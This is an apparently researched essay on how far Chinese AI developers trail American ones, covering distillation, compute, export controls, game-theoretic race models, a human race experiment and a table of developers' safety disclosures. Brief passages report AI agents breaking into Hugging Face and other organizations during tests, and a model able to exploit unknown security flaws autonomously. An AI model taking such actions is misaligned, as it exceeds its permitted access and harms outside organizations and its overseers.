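Followers can copy a leader's skills more directly through distillation, which means training a model on the leader's answers. This avoids most of the cost of reinforcement learning and similar techniques, which are expensive because a model may need many attempts to solve a hard problem. American companies now spend more than half their computing resources on these techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In one experiment, training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest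 model raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had traced over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through more than 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that by September Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Anthropic competes with these companies, and Moonshot attributes the gains in Kimi K3 to its own design changes. Still, the quantities are large enough to matter, since Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

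Researchers disagree about how much distillation contributes. Epoch AI guesses that it could reduce a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold, but not eliminate it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls it a good way to give a model its first reasoning skills, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert writes that the campaigns Anthropic first disclosed probably had very mixed effects, and that nobody knows how much use went undetected.

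Followers can also buy what leaders used earlier. Developers pay for specialist datasets and training environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks). The newest are expensive, and one customer may have exclusive use of them for a time. When that ends, other laboratories buy them and the gap narrows, according to AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*. In ChinaTalk's example, a laboratory that waits a few months pays a tenth of the price for the same training. It can spend the savings elsewhere, but it has lost those months.

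People carry ideas between companies, as Yao Shunyu did when he moved from OpenAI to Tencent. Such moves probably help the leaders more, because they pay better. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* puts Chinese salaries at roughly an eighth of those in American laboratories, although Epoch AI finds that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn only about twice as much as DeepSeek's after adjusting for price differences. Chinese engineers can also use American tools without moving. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that a visitor to several Chinese laboratories in May 2026 met technicians who built their models with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which is blocked in China.

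These channels bring a follower closer to what the leader has already done. To go further, it needs new methods or more compute, and a laboratory with more compute can also test more new methods. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI developed reasoning models and Google developed the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Copying could still help a follower overtake the leader indirectly, because a developer that has copied its way to within a few months of the leader might get past it with one good idea, which would not be enough if it were two years behind.

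### Where the compute is

Estimates of America's advantage in compute differ widely, mostly because they compare different things. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that the United States has 77 per cent of total capacity and China 12 per cent, a ratio of about six to one. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for Forethought, puts the national ratio at nine to one, but estimates that a single leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose work ChinaTalk uses, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

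China can train competitive models despite its shortage of compute because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. RAND argues that the shortage hurts China more in other ways, by leaving it less compute for trying new approaches and serving customers at home and abroad.

China's supply of computing power is also insecure. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that nearly a quarter of it comes from computers that Chinese companies use remotely and another fifth from smuggled chips. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators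 already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Moonshot, which rents most of its training compute abroad, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of that overseas compute.

### How far behind China would be on its own

ChinaTalk puts China's present lag at 6 to 7 months, close to the gap Epoch AI measures, and says the lag would be 13 to 14 months if China could not draw on the leaders' work. The second figure comes mostly from the Institute for Progress. The institute calculates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has risen with compute in the past. It estimates, partly from DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. The remaining 6.5 months match Epoch AI's measurement.

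A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months in this estimate. Distillation recovers two doublings, which makes each Chinese chip as useful as four would be without it. ChinaTalk thinks drafting helps somewhat more than this, because the institute's estimate leaves out cheaper datasets, stolen secrets and the other channels.

The compute ratio may be the weakest input. Parrack writes that the leading American laboratories have only 3.5 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts. With that ratio, the same method would predict a lead of just under six months, which is almost the whole measured gap and would leave hardly anything for drafting to explain. The conversion from compute to time is doubtful too. The institute's figures imply that a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of about 11 months, whereas Astral Codex Ten estimated one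 to two years.

Evidence on distillation is also limited. In the R1 experiments, researchers trained small models and tested them on a few benchmarks, and the savings varied enormously between benchmarks. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese laboratories use their compute more efficiently than American ones, but if they do, some of what it attributes to drafting is due to their own skill. ChinaTalk's headline figures also leave out the two months it would add for unreleased American models. Adding them would put the current gap closer to nine months.

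American companies' new safeguards against distillation offer a rough test of the estimate. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. If these measures last and distillation is worth six months, the gap should widen considerably in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate of up to nine months.

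They may not last. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' exchanges with it as training data. A company can hide a model's reasoning, but a programmer using the model still sees the code it writes and the commands it runs. A Chinese laboratory can test that code and train its own models on what works.

The results will also be hard to interpret. Zhipu has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, and one of The Business Times' sources attributes the delay partly to the safeguards. But GLM-5.5 also has about four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4, and the new rule on overseas computing arrived at the same time, so either could have contributed. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that limits on distillation would affect updates to existing models sooner, while limits on compute would do more to delay the large training runs for the next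 flagship models.

### Two ways of slowing down

ChinaTalk compares two policies. Under one, the government or the companies limit what goes into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate it. Under the other, companies keep developing at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model.

Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of models needs ten times the compute of the one before. A company that halves its compute then loses log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a generation. On the institute's figures, that is a little over three months, or half the American lead. The leading companies would have to give up three quarters of their compute to lose the whole lead. This is why ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it.

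The example assumes a single cut, after which compute grows equally fast in both countries. A fixed cap would shrink the American lead further every year. If Chinese laboratories doubled their compute annually while American compute stood still, a 16-fold American advantage would fall to fourfold in two years, and distillation could close the remaining gap. Limits on automated research might shrink the lead even more. If AI made research one and a half times as fast, a Chinese laboratory that used it freely for a year would gain six months on an American one that didn't use it.

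A delay in release has almost the opposite effect. Suppose China is seven months behind and American companies start to hold back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese laboratories would then have to learn from models up to six months older than they otherwise would. If their progress depended entirely on American models, they would fall 13 months behind. If half of it did, they would fall ten months behind, and if none of it did, they would stay seven months behind.

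But the public would see a smaller gap, because the newest American models on sale would be six months old. In the middle case, China would appear to be four months behind when it was really ten. Politicians who relied on public benchmarks would conclude that the policy was helping China, and might end it just as it was widening the American lead.

Delaying a model's release gives companies and governments more time to test it and repair weak software before the public can use the model. A delay doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, and the company could meanwhile use the unreleased model to build the next one. Anthropic's rule against using a new frontier model this way applies for only 14 days.

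Drafting also matters if American companies stop. Chinese laboratories would reach the level where the Americans stopped after six or seven months, as they would have anyway, and then have nothing newer to copy. On ChinaTalk's figures, they would have needed 13 or 14 months to get there with their own resources alone, so they might make little further progress until then. American companies could therefore stop for about twice the length of their lead before China moved clearly ahead. If China instead keeps its present speed whatever America does, they can stop only for the length of their lead, as Amodei assumes.

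### Spending the advantage in compute

Parrack thinks the United States could slow its frontier research, while continuing to deploy AI, without losing its lead, because that lead comes mainly from being several years ahead in compute, not a few months ahead in research. He adds that working at full speed has already been slower than it looks, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

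More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but research doesn't speed up in proportion, because some experiments must wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the speed when both sides have equally good models, so speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. An American laboratory that had used up its whole lead on safety could therefore match a Chinese rival's pace with less than a third of its own compute. With twice the rival's compute, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and pull ahead again.

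He also argues that if the two countries had equally good models, the United States could still run nine times as many copies, in the economy or in defence against cyberattacks. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left over as China. That figure counts only one American research effort. If four American companies each matched China's research compute, the ratio would fall to 14, which is still a large advantage.

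One of the objections Parrack considers is that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs apart. If China has one unit of compute and four American companies split nine units equally, each company has 2.25. That is more than the pooled Chinese project has, but a company that used two thirds of its chips to serve customers would have only 0.75 left for research. Pooling is therefore a danger mainly if American companies can't move chips from customers to research quickly, or if competition law prevents them from working together.

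Export controls might also fail during the slowdown. America's lead in chips could then shrink quickly, because the world's stock is growing so fast. Suppose America has nine units of chips and China has one, and the total doubles in a year. If China gets three of the ten new units instead of one, America ends the year with 16 units and China with four, so America's advantage falls from ninefold to fourfold. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow for two or three years, because of the controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production, but it is much less sure about the longer run.

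The last danger is that China pulls ahead while the United States holds back, which would matter most if AI had begun to improve itself. Suppose that AI triples the speed of research once it reaches some level of capability, and that the leader reaches this level six months before the follower. By the time the follower gets there, the leader has made progress that would once have taken 18 months. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap between their capabilities has tripled.

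The ninefold advantage would help the United States, because automated researchers need chips too. But if American companies had slowed down and a Chinese laboratory crossed that level well ahead of them, the same arithmetic would favor China, and the American companies might need months to turn their spare chips into better models. A pacing policy therefore needs a way to detect how far Chinese laboratories have automated their research, which public benchmarks don't show.

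### When it would be too late to catch up

No single obstacle would stop China from catching up eventually. If drafting ended, China might be 13 or 14 months behind, but it could still reach any given level of capability that long after the leader. By the institute's conversion, losing all its rented and smuggled compute would set China back a little under three more months. Such delays would prevent it from catching up only if the leader did something irreversible in the meantime, or kept accelerating faster than China could.

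Recursive self-improvement could cause this, especially if the leader also kept its best models private. The follower would then have nothing recent to distil and would need its own compute to automate its research. Chinese chip-makers are not ready to supply that compute. CXMT has begun to make HBM3, a type of memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that the crucial period of an intelligence explosion will fall in 2027 and 2028, when SMIC, China's main maker of advanced chips, will still be catching up. If that period comes ten years later, China may have all the chips it needs.

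Some followers could run out of money before they run out of chips. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are unprofitable and have to keep releasing better models to attract investors, so a year without a better model could put some of them out of business even if their research was sound. Alibaba and Tencent could survive such a year on income from their other businesses. Meta is better placed than any of them because it can buy American chips freely, but it too would have less to copy if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped releasing their best work. Mistral lacks both the chips and the income, and would depend on what others chose to publish.

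## What race models and an experiment say about falling behind and safety

A follower can affect safety long before it overtakes the leader, because a leader that sees it catching up may hurry. Economists and philosophers have built race models to work out when this happens. In each model, a few self-interested developers want to finish first but must give up some speed to be safe. The models differ on whether a close follower is dangerous, mostly because they are based on different assumptions about who can cause a disaster.

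### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that newer ones still cite. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the higher score builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that it avoids disaster. The loser's precautions make no difference, because its AI never gets built.

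A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can draw level by choosing *s* − *D*, and can win by going very slightly lower. It therefore compares two options:

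- If it overtakes, it succeeds with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, which is also the value of this option.
- If it accepts defeat, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.

The follower is indifferent when *s* − *D* = *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* = *D*/*e*. If the leader is more careful than that, the follower drops enough precautions to take the lead, the leader drops some of its own to recover, and so on. They stop when the leader's safety falls to *D*/*e*, because the follower would then rather lose than take more risk. Safety cannot exceed 1, so the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and *D*/*e*.

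| Leader's advantage, *D* | Leader's safety if *e* = 0.25 | If *e* = 0.5 | If *e* = 1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

With an enmity of 0.5, a leader that is 0.5 ahead can choose complete safety. If the follower narrows the gap to 0.4, the chance of disaster rises to 20 per cent, and at 0.1 it rises to 80 per cent. The follower causes this extra danger even though it doesn't win. The danger is greatest when the teams are level, and it would fall again if the follower overtook and built up a large lead of its own.

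This leaves both teams worse off than if both had kept to complete safety. When the gap is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's expected value is 0.2 instead of 1, and the follower's is 0.1 instead of 0.5. But if the leader had kept to complete safety, the follower could have got almost 0.9 by dropping a tenth of its precautions, so the teams would need an agreement and a way for each to check that the other was keeping it.

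### The counterweight argument as a claim about enmity

In this model, the counterweight argument amounts to a claim that enmity (*e*) is high. A developer that says it must build advanced AI because a rival's success would be catastrophic is setting *e* near 1. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who compared Anthropic getting AGI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb, was setting it at least that high. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival makes sense only if OpenAI's enmity towards that rival is low.

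Comparing how bad an accident would be with how bad a rival's monopoly would be implies a value for enmity, *e*. If an accident would be five times as bad, *e* is one fifth, and a leader that is ahead by 0.2 can be completely safe. If a rival's victory would be almost as bad as an accident, as some developers' talk suggests, the leader needs a much larger lead to be completely safe.

If a rival would use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, a follower has good reason to accept some risk to prevent it. But believing this about a rival makes the race more dangerous whether or not it is true. With an advantage of 0.4, the leader's safety falls from 1 to 0.5 when enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

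The follower's enmity matters in the derivation but the leader's does not, because the leader's safety depends on how much risk the follower would take to stop it. A leader can therefore take more precautions if it makes its victory less frightening to others, for example by credibly promising to share the benefits. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects.

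Export controls may have opposing effects on safety. They increase the American lead, but they also give Chinese developers more reason to fear what America would do with it. If the controls raised *D* from 0.2 to 0.3 and China's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

When Dario Amodei writes that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, he assumes a rival that would give up every precaution to win. In the formula, this means enmity is 1, so safety equals *D* and the leader can take precautions that slow it by exactly its lead. If enmity is 0.5, the precautions can slow it by twice its lead, because exploiting the slowdown would be too risky for the follower. Chinese developers may be the kind of rival Amodei assumes, but he would need to show it, and the caution in some Chinese official documents suggests they aren't.

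One team always wins everything in the model, so it does not cover a balance of power. It fits Sam Altman's wish in 2015 that someone other than Google should get there first, but it cannot be used to judge whether Mark Zuckerberg is right that several holders of superintelligence would be safer than one.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also consider larger races in which each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. When µ is 1, dropping every precaution is worth as much as the difference between the weakest possible team and the strongest. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1 and enmity is 0.5:

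| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in every column. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the danger rises because the best two teams tend to be closer together. The average gap between them shrinks from a third with two teams to a sixth with five.

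However, adding teams slightly lowers the chance of disaster if µ is 4 and each team knows only its own capability. The chance falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. But if the teams also know each other's capabilities, going from two to five raises the risk from 12 to 27 per cent.

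Ignorance is safest because a team that has no idea where it stands can't tell when it needs to hurry. Real developers have some idea, since they can compare their models through public tests and customers' reactions. They know less about what rivals are using internally, so their situation is somewhere between the second and third columns. More openness lowers the risk in this example, but would raise it if enmity were greater and µ were larger.

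### Two firms that share one disaster

In the 2013 model, each team chooses one level of safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can instead change speed at any time and respond to each other's progress.

The firms in this model do not choose precautions directly. Safety knowledge advances at a constant rate, a fraction *g* of the fastest rate at which a firm can develop AI. There is no risk as long as the more advanced firm's models stay within what that knowledge can handle. Once they go beyond it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

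Suppose the risk is a constant λ per year whenever the leading model is beyond the safe level. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow because of its own progress at full speed, and β the rate at which they shrink because of a rival's. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm would abandon alone. If both firms start level and at the safe limit, there are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms racing at full speed is an equilibrium, and both keeping permanently to the safe speed is not.
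- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, either is an equilibrium.
- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, keeping to the safe speed is an equilibrium, and both racing whatever happens is not.

Racing makes a firm faster by 1 − *g*. If both firms race, the extra speed adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth of each firm's profits, so both gain by racing when the risk is smaller than that. If its rival will race anyway, a firm that holds back gives up the full (1 − *g*)α, so it will slow down only if the risk is greater than that.

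For example, let α be 20 per cent a year, β 10 per cent, and *g* one half. The firms will then race if the risk of disaster is below 5 per cent a year. Between 5 and 10 per cent, both would do better at the safe speed, but each will race if it expects the other to. In that range, claims that advanced AI is inevitable can help keep both firms racing.

These firms care only about lost profits, so they would accept a yearly risk of almost 5 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. Faster safety research helps too. If *g* rises from one half to three quarters, the two limits fall to 2.5 and 5 per cent, so at a risk of 7 per cent the firms would no longer be stuck in a race. A follower that publishes useful safety research could therefore make it easier for the leaders to slow down.

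In the cautious equilibrium, a follower develops at full speed until it catches up with the leader, which sometimes waits for it. Both firms then keep to the safe speed. If safety knowledge is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it races on. Catching up is harmless here because of the assumption that only the most advanced model creates any risk. That assumption supports the case for building a counterweight, but it is hard to accept if the follower is less careful than the leader, as Amodei fears Chinese laboratories are.

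A second firm can even make the first one safer. A firm with the market to itself would gain the full α from its own progress and lose nothing to a rival's. In the example, it would keep to the safe speed only if the risk were above 10 per cent a year, whereas two firms could restrain each other at 5 per cent or more. Fudenberg and Koh don't make this comparison, but it follows from their formulas. This result is the best support for the balance premise in any of these models, though it assumes that the second firm adds no danger of its own.

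### Hidden capabilities

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the model. A firm that had agreed to the safe speed could secretly race during the delay before deployment. If the delay were six months and safety advanced at half of full speed, the firm would gain three months' progress at full speed before its rival noticed. The rival might then race too, but the first firm would keep its lead.

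If the risk is low, no agreement holds, even with a short delay. If the risk is high enough, an agreement can hold however long the delay is. At risk levels in between, it holds only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed, who could report on a model before the company deployed it. Without such outsiders, holding back new models for testing would lengthen the period in which a company can cheat.

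This seems to contradict the 2013 result that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. In the older model, a team cannot respond later to what it learns, so it can use the knowledge that a rival is close only to decide how many precautions to drop. In the newer model, a firm can also use the information to detect cheating and respond, and fear of that response can deter both firms from cheating. The newer model is probably a better guide to the value of openness, because laboratories release several AI models a year and watch each other closely.

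It is a worse guide to the danger of AI systems used internally, because it assumes that a system creates no risk until its developer deploys it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A company that kept a more dangerous system in-house for six months could cause a disaster before its rivals knew the system existed.

### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares how fast laboratories go when they race with how fast they would go if they jointly set one speed for all. In its model, three equal laboratories each choose what share of their compute to use for making AI more capable. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A disaster at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

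Half of the industry's value is a prize for the commercial leader, and the laboratories share the other half equally. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the prize over that rival by 2.5.

Going more slowly gives safety research more time, so Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the risk before a laboratory accepted it. The risk here is cumulative hazard, which is roughly the probability of disaster when that probability is small. A laboratory has three reasons to demand a large reduction:

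| Reason to hurry | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay |
|---|---:|
| Money is worth more sooner than later | 0.25 points |
| Each laboratory counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds | 0.50 points |
| A head start may take the prize from a rival | 7.5 points |
| Total, after rounding | 8.3 points |

If the laboratories decided together, only the first reason would remain. Each would still prefer to get money sooner, but they would take account of the whole risk, and none could win the prize by being faster. They would accept a month's delay for a reduction in risk one thirty-third as large as a laboratory deciding alone would require.

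Gan inferred the prize's apparently overwhelming importance from assumptions and did not measure it. The calculation starts from an AI Futures Project scenario in which an unrestrained race lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75 per cent of the time. Gan then assumes that laboratories spend half their compute on making AI more capable, and sets the prize's sensitivity to speed at the level needed to explain that spending. Because the other two reasons explain little of it, the prize has to explain the rest. Anyone who doubts the assumed speed therefore has no reason to accept the figure of 7.5.

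| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, with a prize that doesn't reward speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common speed for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One common speed, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

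Removing the prize's reward for speed lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction that a common speed would achieve. If each laboratory first took full account of the risk from its own research, while still competing for the prize, the chance would fall to 33 per cent. Removing the reward for speed after that would achieve only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The average of the reward's shares under the two orderings is 65 per cent.

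That average falls to 44 per cent if an unrestrained race carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 per cent for the risk from AI. At that level the calculation no longer works, because the laboratories would spend more than half their compute on capability research even without a prize. So only people who already think the race is very dangerous can conclude from this calculation that the prize is the main cause of the race.

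Each additional laboratory raises the risk by less than the one before. A third laboratory adds 22 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, a fourth adds six, and a fifth adds nothing, because the others are already spending as much as they can. This weakens the case against late entrants such as xAI and Meta. But Gan assumes that the total risk at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory brings its own risk, the total rises with every entrant, at least up to the five that Gan tried. In a related model that Gan summarizes, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more developers, a larger share goes to speed.

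Restraint by one laboratory would help, but much less than a common rule. If only one of the three cut its research to the common level, its rivals would reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent. If every laboratory instead raised the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance would fall to 54 per cent, but the laboratories would also race faster and lose part of the benefit. Gan therefore expects little from the White House Accord, under which companies promise safety audits but accept no limit on speed.

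Openness works better in this model. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each would bear all the extra risk that its research caused. The laboratories would then slow down to the common speed without being told to. DeepSeek's openness is different because the leaders can use its findings while keeping theirs private. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals that would read the published findings. He treats catastrophe as a loss of control, which excludes the danger that criminals might misuse the findings.

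All three laboratories start level, so Gan has no result about a follower. However, the formula for the prize implies that a close race creates the most pressure, and that a laboratory far behind has less reason to hurry. When the three are level, arriving a month earlier raises a laboratory's expected value by 2.5 per cent. The gain is only 1.6 per cent for a laboratory about 20 months behind two level rivals, with a 10 per cent chance of the prize, and 1.1 per cent for one with an 80 per cent chance.

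### How people played

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited players online and matched them in anonymous pairs. Each player acted as a company, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe development moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe development one and a half.

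The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. Players earned a little in every round, and more for Unsafe moves. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

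In the two riskier groups, players had a lot to gain from both choosing Safe. Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each over nine rounds. Two who always chose Unsafe would each earn an average of 27 units in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent, and 7 in the group with a maximum risk of 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both groups.

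The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after people did not play as expected. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and is not significant after allowing for the players' backgrounds and attitudes to risk. The groups also differed in other ways. About 69 per cent of players in the 10 per cent group were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group.

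### Whether falling behind made players less safe

The paper's main regressions cover 338 players and 2,888 decisions. Its main findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. Patterns found this way are worth testing again, but the risk of a fluke is higher than for results that confirm a registered prediction.

The best-supported pattern is that players followed their rivals. When both had been playing Safe and the rival then played Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high as when the rival stayed Safe. This association is statistically significant in both full versions of the analysis. It is smaller and just misses significance in the registered type of analysis, which allows some pairs to be more aggressive than others throughout. Part of the pattern may therefore come from pairs that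 settled into a habit. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading it as proof that one move caused the next.

The evidence for the title's claim is weaker. The two full versions differ only in whether they account for the player's first move. In both, the effect of race position depends on what both players did in the previous round. The figures below are sums of the published coefficients and show how the log-odds of choosing Unsafe changed with each extra step a player was ahead. A negative number fits the title, because it means players who were behind took more risks.

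| Previous round | Ignoring the first move | Allowing for the first move |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both played Safe | −0.24 | −0.30 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.25 | +0.21 |

The paper reports significance tests only for the first row. That effect is barely significant when the analysis controls for the first move (*p* = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (*p* = 0.113). With that control, each step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter. After a player's own Unsafe move, the sign appears to reverse, with players who were further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The sign is also positive, though not significant, in simpler models that estimate one effect for all situations.

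The positive figures may simply reflect that unsafe moves put a player ahead, so people who like making them tend to be in front and to keep making them. Fear of falling behind could still affect players without showing up clearly in the figures. But "drives" is too strong. The results suggest that when both players had just been careful, the one behind may have been somewhat more likely to stop being careful.

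That would still matter to a leader thinking about slowing down, since the follower might take the opportunity to run more risks. The stronger pattern, imitating a rival's last move, suggests a different remedy. If developers copy each other's carelessness, one that proves it is being careful may lead its rivals to be somewhat more careful too, whether it is ahead or behind.

### What the players cannot tell us about laboratories

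Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have played without one. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure. They may be right, but they varied only the size of the risk, not the number of competitors or the value of winning, so their results can't show how much either of those matters.

The players were also anonymous individuals who met for one short game. Laboratories know their rivals, have reputations with customers and regulators, and can negotiate. Their employees may refuse to work on something they consider reckless. These differences could make laboratories more careful than the players. But the players had only a few pounds at stake, far less than laboratories invest, and larger stakes might make people hurry more.

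Players lost money if a rival company won, but nobody told them that the rival would use its technology to dominate everyone. The experiment is therefore evidence about competition for a prize, which is only part of the counterweight argument. Someone who believes that a rival would become a dictator might take far greater risks than someone competing for £2.

The most important difference is that only a winner could suffer the setback, and it harmed nobody else, so a player could do better by staying slightly behind. With a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who chose Safe once and then copied an Unsafe rival would finish half a step behind and keep about 17 units after nine rounds. Matching the rival from the start would earn only 7 on average, because the two would tie and both face the risk of a setback. Staying half a step behind would not protect a laboratory in this way, because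 it would suffer along with everyone else if the leader lost control of a superintelligence.

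## Safety work and disclosure at leading and following developers

Real developers leave a fuller record than the players in that experiment did. They publish safety rules, test results and accident reports, and in 2026 several temporarily stopped work. The table compares six developers. Its grades, and most of its information about Meta, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Mistral, come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026, so the grades don't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Mistral Large 4.

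| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | DeepSeek | Zhipu | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No full one |
| Grade for testing its main models for dangerous abilities | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F | F |
| Outside testing | Four organizations, from November 2026 | METR, with access to internal data and staff | Irregular, a security start-up | American government, after release | British government, after release | Unclear |
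| Serious incidents made public in 2026 | Several, including Hugging Face | Break-ins at three organizations | Break-in at one company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Competitor clause | Yes | Yes | Unclear | None published | None published | Unclear |
| Pause or delay for safety in 2026 | Two training pauses and one model held back | Some training paused, next model delayed | Muse delayed | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

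DeepSeek may have tested a model for dangerous abilities, or held one back, without telling anyone, so "unclear" doesn't mean "no". OpenAI and Anthropic publish such tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, for example, concluded that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

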